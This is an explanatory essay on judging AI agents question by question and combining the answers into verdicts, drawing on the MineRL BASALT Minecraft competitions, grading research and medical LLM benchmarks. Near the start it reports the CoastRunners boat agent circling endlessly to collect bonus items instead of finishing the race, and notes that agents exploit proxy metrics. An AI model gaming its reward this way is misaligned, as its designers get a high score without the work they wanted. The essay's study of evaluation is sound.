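# Judging AI agents attribute by attribute, and combining the answers into an overall verdict

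## How judges compared Minecraft agents question by question

In attribute-by-attribute evaluation, people judge an AI system by answering several narrow questions about its behaviour before, or instead of, one broad question. For example, a person who watches two programs each try to build a house in a video game could immediately name the better attempt. Or they could first decide which program chose the better site, which used more suitable materials and which did less damage along the way, before judging the attempts overall. Researchers use this method when no computer program can calculate a score, and they disagree about what to do with the narrow answers.

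Here, an agent is a system judged on its actions in a task. Human players also count as agents when they take the same test. The judge is the person or language model that evaluates the agents. An attribute is one quality that a judge can assess separately, such as efficiency or choice of location, and an attribute question is a question about one attribute. The overall verdict is the answer to which agent is better, all things considered.

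The MineRL BASALT competitions provide a detailed public record of this method in use. They ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams submitted agents that play Minecraft, the open-ended building game, and paid judges watched pairs of videos of the agents.

### Tasks without a programmed score

Most game-playing agents learn from a reward function, a piece of code that turns events in the game into a number. The number can go up while the agent does nothing its designer wanted. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, recall an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept raising its score by circling forever to collect bonus items, and never finished the race. They argue that a reward function should be treated as possibly flawed evidence of what the designer wants.

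They picked Minecraft because players pursue all sorts of goals in it, so the game itself gives little away about which goal the designer has in mind. Many Atari games are different: an agent that fails to play towards winning soon gets stuck or dies, and even an agent with no reward signal at all, driven only by curiosity, tends to score well. The four BASALT tasks come with a short description in English and no reward function:

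- FindCave: starting on a plain, the agent must find a naturally formed cave within three minutes, without digging down to make one.
- MakeWaterfall: starting in the mountains with a bucket of water, the agent must build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: the agent must build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
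- BuildVillageHouse: the agent must build a new house in the style of the village, again without harming the village, and then give a brief tour of it.

A program could probably detect the waterfall's flowing water, but it would be harder to write one that judges whether the waterfall is scenic. Shah and colleagues concede that nearly any measure other than human judgement would need a formal specification, which these tasks lack. Rough substitutes can be drawn from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper that released the competition's data, which counted what human players did in recorded demonstrations. A waterfall took them 84 seconds on average and a house 391, and a typical house needed about 180 clicks of the mouse button that places blocks. An agent that never clicks has built nothing, but one that clicks 180 times may still have built only a heap of rubble. *BEDD*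 warns against training agents towards such numbers because agents can easily exploit them.

Human judges could also score each video separately, say out of ten. Milani and colleagues see two problems with that: it is unclear what score to give an agent that completed half the task, and one judge's six may not match another's. Comparing two videos avoids both problems, but judges must still decide how much each part of the performance matters. Suppose one agent builds its waterfall in a ditch and photographs it badly, while the other climbs with evident purpose but never pours the water. The task description does not specify how to weigh a finished waterfall against competent movement, so the judge has to decide. One real judge faced a similar choice between two agents that had not finished, and preferred the one that at least seemed to know how to get around over the one that could not climb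 the side of a mountain.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The judges in 2022 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To take part, a worker needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz, with questions such as what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt the player. The job paid $3.75 on the assumption that one evaluation would take 15 minutes, but it took about five in practice.

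When a worker accepted a job, the website drew one of the four tasks at random, then picked the pair of videos whose comparison was expected to remove the most uncertainty from the ranking. Both videos always used the same seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world, so both agents started at the same point in the same terrain.

Suppose the draw produced the waterfall task. The judge read the task description at the top of the page and could open example videos of good attempts, with an explanation of what made them good. Minecraft has no camera, so judges read on the page that a player takes the picture by throwing a snowball while facing the waterfall. (The instructions to the 2022 contestants had the agent press the Escape key instead, which ends the recording. This makes little difference to the judge, since the last moment of the video is the photograph.) The two videos appeared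 below the description, labeled Left Player and Right Player.

The judge then answered two direct questions: whether each player had made a waterfall, and whether the player's video ended with such a waterfall in view. Natural waterfalls did not count. A direct question concerns one agent at a time, and its answer should not depend on the opponent. The answer can be yes for both agents or for neither.

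The judge then answered four comparative questions, each with the options Left Player, Draw, Right Player and N/A. They chose which player moved more efficiently, which found the better location for its waterfall, which took the better picture, and which seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player". A dull location would beat a terrible one but lose to a good one, so a win is only indirect evidence of how well an agent did.

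The comparative answers depend partly on the direct ones. If neither agent created a waterfall, the form instructs the judge to mark the location question as a draw, and the picture question works the same way. A draw on location can therefore mean that the two sites were equally good or that neither agent built a waterfall, and only the direct answers distinguish these cases. If only one agent built a waterfall, the answer to the location question is nearly determined, so adding up the answers risks counting that agent's single success two or three times.

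The judge then gave an overall verdict by answering "Which player is better overall?" with Left Player, Right Player or Draw, and had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their retrospective on the 2022 competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report checking these justifications for duplicates and irrelevant text. They discarded 417 answers as low in quality.

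The order of the questions on this form matters for later uses of the data. The attribute questions come before the overall question, so a judge who works down the page gives the verdict just after answering six narrower questions. A judge could also have decided on the verdict while watching the videos and filled in the rest afterwards, and the answers would look the same. Every judge received the attribute questions, so there are no verdicts from judges who saw only the overall question, and the data can't be used to tell whether the narrower questions changed anyone's mind.

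In the instructions, the organisers told judges that the more specific questions "may help you decide" which player completes the task better. They did not say how to weigh location against efficiency, or require the agent that won more attributes to win overall. A judge could choose Left for efficiency, location and picture, then choose Right overall, without breaking any rule.

The wording is also slightly inconsistent, because judges are instructed to decide which player is better at solving the task, but the last question is about which is better *overall*. Looking human isn't part of making a waterfall, so a judge who sticks to the instructions would give no credit for it. A judge who takes "overall" literally might give credit for it, having just answered a question about it.

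In the 2021 proposal, organisers Shah and colleagues worried that a team whose agent scored badly would have no idea why. They meant the answers to the attribute questions to explain the score, but admitted that judges might also respond to features the form leaves out.

### What the published dataset contains

The resulting dataset is the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, or BEDD. Its evaluation part holds 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, who spent 273 hours on them between November 2022 and January 2023. The comparisons cover 17 agents: one from each of the top 13 teams of 2022, a baseline that imitates recorded human play, an agent that acts at random, and two expert human players who also co-wrote the paper. Each record lists the two agents, their videos, the overall verdict, the written justification and the answers to the attribute questions.

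The forms differ a good deal from task to task:

| Task | Comparisons | Direct questions | Comparative questions | Draws among overall verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 1 | 7 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 2 | 4 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 6 | 4 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 1 | 7 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues report a total of 27,905 individual answers. This equals the number of comparisons in each row multiplied by the number of questions on its form, including the overall question, and summed across rows. The total therefore counts every question put to a judge, including those where the judge chose N/A. It consists of 3,049 overall verdicts and 24,856 attribute answers, or roughly eight attribute answers for each verdict.

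The pen form is nearly a checklist, with direct questions about whether the animals could escape, whether there were at least two of one type, whether the pen held only one type, whether it had a gate, whether it stood next to a house and whether the player harmed the village. The cave form has only one direct question, whether the player found and entered a cave, followed by seven comparisons of speed, searching and the like. These differences reflect the tasks, but they also make the attribute answers a different sort of evidence for each task.

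Over a third of the overall verdicts in 2022 were draws. The organisers regard a draw as uninformative, and they collected extra comparisons for the pen and the house because the agents there were so hard to tell apart. The 2022 figure was still a large improvement on 2021, when 80% of verdicts were draws. The agents may have improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small pool of hired contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, and they say this change may account for the difference.

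The busiest worker gave about a tenth of the answers, and around ten workers gave more than 100 each, so no single person's taste dominates. The organisers collected no demographic information, so the answers can't be used to check whether, for instance, older and younger players look for different things in a waterfall.

### From verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts have to be converted into a ranking, which is harder when each agent has been compared with only some of the others. The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system widely used in Microsoft's online games. It treats each comparison as a match and keeps an estimate of each agent's skill, along with a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of that estimate. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it. The change is large for a newcomer, since there is little data on it, and small for an agent with a long record.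 Beating a strong opponent also raises the estimate more than beating a weak one.

Elo, the older system from chess, shares the last of these properties, but under Elo the winner gains exactly the points that the loser gives up, and the system doesn't measure uncertainty. In BASALT, a measure of uncertainty puts error bars on the ranking and lets the website choose the next pair of videos for which a verdict will be most informative. This saves money, since each verdict costs $3.75.

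The agents had to do four tasks, so the organisers still needed a way to merge four ratings. They took each agent's skill estimate *x* on a task and normalised it as

(*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ is the mean of the estimates for that task and σ is their standard deviation. The floor of 1 stops tiny differences from blowing up on a task where all the agents behave alike. They then summed the results over the tasks. GoUp, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase that combined image recognition with hand-written scripts, came first with an average of 0.73. UniTeam, in second place, was better at finding caves (0.56 against 0.31) but far behind on waterfalls and houses, and averaged 0.13. The two human experts averaged 2.43 and 2.17, and the random agent −1.35.

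The organisers decided in advance that all tasks should count equally, and they used a formula to produce the final score. They set no weights for the attributes within a task and had no formula for combining them. By their account, the official ranking used only the overall verdicts. Milani and colleagues write in the retrospective that judges chose which agent better completed the task and that the TrueSkill scores came from those choices.

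*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which describes the agent UniTeam entered, contradicts the organisers by saying that the judges' answers about human-likeness also went into the match history. The organisers' account is preferable because they ran the evaluation, and their 2021 proposal and both of their 2023 papers describe a rating built on one choice per pair.

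### What the attribute answers added

The 24,856 attribute answers did not affect the ranking. Milani and colleagues used them to chart, for each task, how strongly the judges thought each of six agents showed each attribute. The agents were the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, the imitation baseline and the random agent.

The waterfall chart is the most instructive. GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate close to the human players', so a pass-or-fail test would have made it look close to human. But it did poorly on everything else, including the location of the waterfall and the quality of the picture. In the cave chart, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find them. This suggests to the authors that its cave detector was the weak part, which is something an engineer can act on and could not have learned from its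 FindCave rating of 0.31 alone.

Readers can also use the charts to check the judges. An agent that presses buttons at random should score badly on every attribute except harm to the village, which it may well avoid because it does little of anything. A high score on a single attribute can therefore be a by-product of incompetence. But if such an agent scored well on choice of location, something would be wrong with the judges' answers.

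These charts rest on much less data than the full 3,049 comparisons, because only 394 of those compared two of the six agents with each other. Spread evenly over four tasks, that would give each agent about 33 comparisons per task, which is enough to distinguish a human from a random agent but rather few for distinguishing two middling programs.

The paper charts agents' attribute scores, which readers can compare with the agents' TrueSkill ratings, but neither the paper nor its appendices fit a mapping from one to the other. Such a mapping would give each attribute a weight, a number for how much it counts towards the overall verdict, and would show whether judges cared more about the picture than about the route up the mountain. The paper does suggest that the dataset could help, among other uses, in "understanding which factors most strongly influence overall assessments of behavior".

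*AlignDiff* (2023), a paper on fitting an agent's behaviour to people's differing preferences, also asked people about attributes. In its questionnaires, 424 people ranked videos of agents by the strength of particular attributes, with a written explanation of each attribute beside the videos. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the judge may be a language model (an LLM judge) and may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Whether the judges are human or machine, there are four main views on how to use their answers. Some evaluators trust the overall verdict and use the attribute answers to explain it, as the BASALT organisers did. Others would compute the verdict from the attribute scores, using a rule fixed before anyone sees the judgements. A third group would also use a formula, but would learn its weights from data so that the attribute answers predict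 judges' actual overall choices. A fourth would replace the single verdict with an attribute profile, which lists the scores side by side with no total, so that readers who care about different things can draw their own conclusions.

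## The case for trusting the overall verdict and using attributes to explain it

The BASALT organisers ranked agents by overall verdicts alone and used the attribute answers to explain the results. Shah and colleagues expected these explanations to be incomplete, because judges may also rely on implicit features that nobody thought to ask about.

This admission is also the best reason for putting the overall verdict first. Suppose judges dislike an agent that spins on the spot before every move, and the form has no question about spinning. They can still mark the agent down overall, but a score computed from the form would ignore the spinning. The missing question makes the explanation incomplete, but the ranking still reflects everything the judges saw. This helps only if the judges are right to mind the spinning. If spinning has nothing to do with the task, leaving it out improves the score.

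### No list covers everything

Education researchers have had a similar dispute about marking essays. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two methods. In analytic grading, a teacher judges the work on each of several preset criteria, then combines the results, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the work as a whole and gives reasons afterwards. Sadler thinks analytic grading often gives the wrong result for tasks that have no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

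Published lists for marking essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler had earlier collected more than 50, and says there could have been more. Any list short enough to use is therefore a sample, and some essays will have important features it leaves out. He suggests accepting a list only if nobody can find an outstanding work that fails to excel on at least one criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but still isn't very good. The waterfall form would probably fail this test, because many judges would call an agent's work outstanding if it built a spectacular waterfall and photographed it perfectly, even if it moved inefficiently.

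Some of the judges' written comments also cover things that aren't on the form. One judge of the cave task complained that the left player "went AFK" (away from keyboard), meaning that the player stood idle. The cave form has no question about idling, though the one about efficient movement comes close.

Sadler doubts that adding questions would solve the problem, because there is no natural place to stop dividing qualities, and more pieces are harder to put back together. Milani and colleagues point out that even their question about human-likeness could be split up, since an agent might resemble a novice or an expert. Sadler also thinks that people can't put some qualities into words and learn to recognise them only through experience. A teacher may be sure that an essay is exceptional without being able to name the criterion it meets. Even if the teacher can name it, giving credit for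 a criterion that isn't on the announced list would break a promise to the students. BASALT judges can give credit for such qualities because their verdict isn't tied to the questions on the form.

### Attributes that depend on one another

A good location matters little if the agent never builds a waterfall. The importance of location therefore changes from one pair of videos to the next, and a single weight can't capture that. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about article summaries. A good summary keeps the details that matter most, and which ones matter depends on the article.

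Sadler counts how many such dependencies there could be. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and for any pair the combination might be worth more or less than the two scores suggest. They also form 42 larger groups. The waterfall form has six attribute questions, so the same numbers apply to it. Nobody would write a rule for all 57 combinations, and a judge who looks at the whole performance doesn't have to. (Sadler concedes that it is unclear how many of the larger combinations a human brain can take into account.)

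But most of those 57 combinations probably don't matter. Sadler gives an example of one that does, an essay that barely addresses the question. Good presentation can't make up for that failure, and giving credit for the presentation misleads the student. An evaluator who uses a formula could handle this with one condition, such as giving no credit for anything else unless there is a waterfall. So the argument is strong against simply adding up scores, but much weaker against a rule with a few sensible conditions.

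Sadler also exempts tasks where the criteria cover everything quality means. His example is a method for solving a class of problems, which teachers can judge by whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. The animal pen is close to such a task, since its form is nearly a checklist. The case for trusting the overall verdict is much stronger for the waterfall, because it has to be beautiful.

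### Whether people judge better without a list

Experienced teachers told Sadler of brilliant essays that were not outstanding on every criterion, and of mediocre ones that did well on all. They generally trusted their overall impression over the criteria. But Sadler collected these cases in conversations with academics and gives no counts, and there is no independent measure of essay quality to show who was right. He prefers holistic grading in principle because it can take more into account. However, an overall impression can also take in things that should not count, such as how good the previous essay was or how cooperative the student is. Sadler acknowledges this, and concludes only that holistic grading deserves more research.

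*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) used expert opinion as an outside standard. The first study compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's.

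Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Rating many attributes can make their judgements more moderate, so the options look more alike.

The experiment is awkward for the BASALT organisers because their judges answer six to ten attribute questions before giving a verdict, much like the students who rated every attribute. It supports trusting the overall choices of people who have not just worked through a list. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler describes the holistic model as making the overall judgement first and unpacking it afterwards, which is the opposite of the order on the BASALT form.

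It is unclear, though, how far a result about jam and courses applies to Minecraft videos. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the type of task matters. As in the earlier research, giving reasons made people do worse on an intuitive task, but it helped them on an analytical one. BASALT judges do both kinds of task. They decide which waterfall makes the better picture, which is a matter of taste much like rating jam, and they also check facts, such as whether a pen has a gate.

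Expertise may also matter. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way. The BASALT judges had passed a basic Minecraft quiz, which puts them between the students and the experts, though probably nearer the students in judging scenery.

Experts' taste in jam may not be a good standard for anyone else's, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured people's later satisfaction with what they had chosen. In their experiment, people who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it afterwards. They allow that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed, but argue that the change in attitude can leave people worse off.

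Other work gives reason for caution. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports that having to justify judgements lowered people's confidence but didn't change their accuracy or method. This is evidence against the idea that justification is harmful in general, though explaining how one reached a judgement is different from analysing why one likes a jam. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, of New York University, filmed a version of the experiment with five jams, and the people who gave no reasons again came closer to the experts' ranking. They made the film for teaching, so it adds little as a replication. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (2009) reports that a bolder claim, that people make complex choices better without conscious deliberation, has replicated poorly. Wilson and Schooler's result doesn't depend on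 that claim, because their control group could think about the choice as usual.

There is decent evidence that analysing one's reasons can make matters of taste harder to judge, but little evidence that it harms judgement in general. This is a reason to keep an overall question on the waterfall form, though it gives little reason to distrust a checklist for the animal pen.

### What the explanations are good for

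The attribute answers are most useful to engineers trying to improve an agent. GoUp's agent already created waterfalls at close to the human rate, so the team would have wasted its time improving how the agent handled the bucket. The next gains were likely to come from choosing a better site and view.

The cave result is more specific, because it led Milani and colleagues to suspect the program's cave detection. This is plausible because GoUp's programmers had divided each task into a fixed sequence of steps and used computer vision to identify the goal, in this case the cave. An engineer could therefore test the detector separately by showing it pictures with and without caves. The same diagnosis would be less useful for an agent trained as a single network, which may have no separate cave detector to repair.

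The diagnosis explains why the agent failed to find caves, but not why a judge preferred another agent, which may have won for different reasons. For a team trying to improve its program, the diagnosis is usually enough, as long as the judges described the video accurately. A team that wants to know why it lost also needs the judge's reasons for preferring the other agent.

Such descriptions may be inaccurate. Sadler reports that teachers often agree on the overall grade for an essay but disagree considerably about its separate criteria. If Minecraft judges behave the same way, a team could get a stable rank but advice that depends on which judges it was assigned.

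Another way to explain verdicts is to have the people being judged judge each other's work. Shah and colleagues planned a public leaderboard that required teams to compare other teams' agents after making their first submission. They expected the comparisons to take an hour or two in total, and wanted them to show teams how judges would see their agents. Sadler similarly proposes that students grade classmates' work as a whole and then write down their reasons. A contestant who has watched twenty pairs of videos may notice features that the organisers never thought to ask about.

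### Verdicts that nobody can check

The main objection to this view is that an overall verdict is hard to audit. A losing team can read the judge's justification, but no rule links the answers to the verdict, so the team can't point to the step where the judge went wrong. The organisers could show the same videos to new judges, and Shah and colleagues expected a repeat to give similar results. Agreement would make it unlikely that the ranking was one judge's whim, but it wouldn't show what the judges were responding to, or whether the same irrelevant feature had impressed them all.

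The attribute answers are supposed to fill this gap, but judges may come up with their reasons after reaching a verdict. *Rationalization is rational* (2022) gives the example of a man who shoots someone and then concludes from having done so that the victim had threatened his life, and notes that psychologists have documented such reasoning exhaustively. Graders do a milder version of this. *Mark My Words* (Bloxham, Boyd and Orr, 2011) found that university lecturers who used the written criteria did so largely to check or justify a decision they had already made. Sadler reports that some teachers adjust the scores for the separate criteria until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves.

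This also counts against computed scores. If a teacher chooses a grade first and then fills in the score sheet to match, the sheet still looks like a calculation, and Sadler complains that such sheets make it harder for students to question the grade. A formula makes a verdict easier to audit only if the judge scored the attributes before deciding on the verdict.

In BASALT, a judge who had already decided that the left player was better might also have credited it with the better location and picture. The GoUp results can't rule this out. Judges were asked directly whether an agent created a waterfall, which is visible in the video, but they were asked to compare the players on location and picture. GoUp's agent could have done well on the direct question and badly on the comparisons simply because judges who preferred its human opponents overall also favored them on location and picture.

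As a partial check, the published data could be used to count how often judges gave an attribute to the player they rated worse overall. Milani and colleagues don't report that count. If it were close to zero, the comparative answers would add little to the verdict. A higher count would show that judges could separate the attributes from their overall preference, but it wouldn't prove that the attributes had led to that preference.

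Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve the problem. Judges who answer the attribute questions first may give a worse verdict, as Wilson and Schooler's students did, and judges who answer them last have a verdict to defend. The organisers could instead have one judge pick the better player and another, who never sees that choice, describe what each player did. That would cost more, and the second judge could still form an opinion about who won, but they wouldn't be describing the players to justify the first judge's verdict.

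## The case for combining attribute scores by a rule fixed in advance

If an evaluator calculates the overall verdict from the attribute answers, nobody has to guess how a judge weighed them. When judges decide the overall verdict themselves, one BASALT judge may care mostly about the photograph and another about competent movement, so a team's rank depends partly on which judges watched its videos. A judge's priorities may also shift from one pair to the next. Under a fixed rule, the evaluator chooses the weights before seeing any judgements and applies them to every pair. A losing team can repeat the calculation and say whether it disputes an answer, such as who took the better picture, or a weight.

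The rule only governs how answers are combined, though, so it can't stop judges from choosing answers to fit a verdict they have already reached. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the weights only after the judging, so judges can't tell exactly which answers would produce the total they want.

### Five rules applied to one pair of videos

In a hypothetical comparison of two agents on a waterfall task, agent A moves more efficiently and looks more human, while agent B chooses the better location, takes the better picture, and is the only one to make a waterfall.

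To combine the answers, let *dᵢ* be 1 if agent A wins attribute *i*, −1 if agent B wins it and 0 for a draw. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of attribute *i*, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The geometric mean uses scores rather than wins, so it needs a score *sᵢ* for each agent on each attribute.

| Rule | Formula | Can strengths make up for a weakness? | Winner of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
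| Weighted sum | *D* = Σ *wᵢdᵢ*; A wins if *D* > 0, B if *D* < 0 | Yes, at a rate set by the weights | A, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Equal weights | The same sum, with every *wᵢ* = 1/*n* for *n* attributes | Yes, one for one | Tie |
| Count of attributes won | Attributes A wins minus attributes B wins | Yes, whatever the margins | Tie |
| Gate, then sum | If only one agent passes the gate, it wins; otherwise use *D* | Not for failing the gate | B |
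| Geometric mean | *G* = Π *sᵢ*^*wᵢ* for each agent; the higher *G* wins | Partly, and never for a score of zero | B, if A scores zero for location |

With equal weights, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, a tie. If efficiency and human-likeness get 0.3 each and location and picture get 0.2 each, the sum is 0.2. These weights look reasonable, but under them A wins a waterfall contest without making a waterfall. With a gate that rules out any agent that made no waterfall, B wins whatever the other weights are.

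The evaluator could get the same result by adding the finished waterfall as a fifth attribute with a weight above one half, because the other four could then never outweigh it. With a smaller weight, good walking could still make up for a missing waterfall. The drawback of a gate is that one wrong answer can make the verdict wrong, for example if a judge mistakes a natural waterfall for one that the agent built. The rule also has to cover pairs in which neither agent passes. Calling them all ties would be simple, but falling back on the sum shows which agent came closer.

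Adding up attribute results with equal weights always gives the same verdict as counting the attributes each agent wins, if each result is only a win, loss or draw. The two methods can disagree when the evaluator has scores. If agent A scores 9, 5 and 5 and agent B scores 3, 6 and 6, A has the higher total (19 against 15), but B wins two of the three attributes. A count ignores the size of each win, which is sensible if judges' scores are unreliable but discards useful information if they are reliable.

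The geometric mean penalises uneven performance. An agent with scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one with four 5s, but its geometric mean is only 3. A zero on any attribute makes the overall score zero. That is appropriate if an agent asked to build a waterfall builds none, but an agent that built an excellent waterfall would also get zero overall if it scored zero for looking human. The geometric mean requires scores that are not negative, so the BASALT organisers could not have applied it to their normalised ratings, many of which are below zero.

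The rule must also specify whether N/A counts as a draw or as missing. Under a weighted sum, this choice doesn't change the winner of a single pair, but it can affect the result when the evaluator averages several pairs.

Suppose a judge compares agents A and B twice on four equally weighted attributes. The first time, neither agent makes a waterfall, so the judge marks location and picture N/A, and A wins on efficiency and human-likeness. The second time, B wins three attributes and A wins one, which gives −0.5. If N/A counts as a draw, the first result is 0.5 and the two cancel out. If N/A counts as missing, the evaluator divides by the total weight of the questions the judge answered, so the first result becomes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and A leads by 0.25 on average.

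When neither agent made a waterfall, N/A is better read as a draw, which is also the BASALT form's instruction. Treating it as missing would make efficient walking count for more because the agents failed at the task. Treating N/A as missing makes more sense when the judge couldn't see something, for example because the video was damaged.

### Why rough weights often do well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended crude weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one example, people predicted graduate students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and earlier grades, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Putting the measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights estimated by regression gave 0.57 when tested on new students. Estimated weights partly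 fit chance patterns in the sample used to estimate them, which equal weights avoid.

Some simple mathematics shows why the exact weights often matter so little. Suppose the attributes are unrelated and on a common scale. The totals from two sets of weights, *u* and *v*, then have a correlation of

Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / √(Σ *uᵢ*² × Σ *vᵢ*²).

If four attributes are uncorrelated, weighting them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives totals that correlate at 0.91 with those from equal weights, even though the largest weight is four times the smallest. The qualities of a good performance are usually correlated, which makes the agreement closer. If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.5, for example, the totals correlate at 0.98.

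The argument for crude weights requires a common scale and agreement on which direction is better for each attribute. It also concerns average results over many cases. In the waterfall example, the two sets of weights produce overall scores that correlate at 0.98 even when the attributes are unrelated, but they give different winners for A and B because the two agents' strengths almost cancel out. Crude weights are therefore safer for ranking agents over many varied comparisons than for deciding between two closely matched agents.

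Dawes could also check his predictions against the students' eventual grades. An evaluator judging the beauty of a waterfall has no such outcome. The evaluator can show that two formulas usually agree, but that doesn't show that either measures beauty.

### How the 2021 winner depended on the formula

The BASALT organisers used a fixed rule to combine ratings across tasks, and it decided who won in 2021. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, published these scores for the four best teams:

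| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 |
| BuildVillageHouse | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

KAIROS won on the average, although obsidian scored higher on three of the four tasks. NotYourRL also beat KAIROS on those three tasks, and obsidian beat NotYourRL on three. A count of tasks won would therefore have put obsidian first and KAIROS last among the top three. (Such counts don't always give a clear order, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.)

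Either result is defensible. KAIROS was far better than anyone else at making waterfalls, and counting task wins would treat its 2.60 lead over obsidian there as equal to obsidian's 0.21 lead on houses. But a competition that set four tasks to encourage general methods might well prefer the team that did better on most of them.

The organisers normalised these scores in the same way as the 2022 ratings, dividing by each task's standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. Shah and colleagues wanted to stop any one task from having too much influence on the final scores while preserving the size of the differences between agents.

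The house task shows how much this minimum mattered. All the agents did about equally badly on it, and the 11 published scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Dividing by that would have made every difference on houses about 11 times larger. If the organisers had divided by the actual standard deviation on every task, obsidian would have won easily, with an average of about 1.3. KAIROS would have had about 0.5 and finished fourth, behind mina.

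The organisers had good reason to keep the minimum. A typical TrueSkill rating had an uncertainty of around 0.7, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on houses were mostly noise. But the minimum also meant that the four tasks didn't count equally in practice. They had the same weight in the formula, but the waterfall scores varied about 11 times as much as the house scores and did far more to decide the order. Attribute scores could have the same problem if, say, judges used the whole scale for pictures and gave nearly everyone a 5 for efficiency.

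The top team's lead was also too small to mean much. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, a team's average has an uncertainty of up to about 0.35, much larger than the 0.06 gap between KAIROS and obsidian. Shah and colleagues think a second evaluation could plausibly put the top three in a different order.

### Points, counts and averages in recent benchmarks

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses a weighted sum to grade language models' answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

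*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things that an answer should not do. The score for one conversation is

Σ *wⱼzⱼ* / Σ max(*wⱼ*, 0),

where *wⱼ* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *zⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is the highest possible total. One conversation can have a negative score, but the evaluator limits the final average to between 0 and 1. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

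In a weighted sum, good points can make up for bad ones. Suppose a rubric for medical answers awards 10, 5 and 5 points for three pieces of useful information and subtracts 10 for dangerous advice. An answer with all three pieces and the dangerous advice scores 10 out of 20, the same as a safe answer that leaves out only the 10-point item. Many patients would not think these answers equally good. An evaluator who agreed with them could use a gate that fails any answer containing dangerous advice, or a much larger penalty.

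The successor, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own questions. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, reports that the benchmark's makers chose 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a wider collection, uses its length-adjusted score because response length can influence automated grading. This adjustment is also part of a fixed rule, and it makes the evaluator's view of long answers explicit.

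*MDIA* also shows what outsiders can find when the procedure is public. It reports that the reference code passes on only the user's last message, while the rubric assumes the whole conversation. In 115 of the 525 cases, the conversation contains a second user message that refines the question. The paper also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider sells models. A fixed rule can't remove that conflict, because the provider chooses the criteria and the points, but it lets others see those choices.

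Averages can also hide how incomplete an answer is. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. It reported the share of criteria met and a second score that gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. An answer that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, gets (*s* − 9)/21 of full credit, so meeting 10 earns about 5% and meeting all 30 earns 100%.

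The 11 models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule. Every model's score fell by 19.2 to 21.9 points, so the rule affected the models' scores much more than their order.

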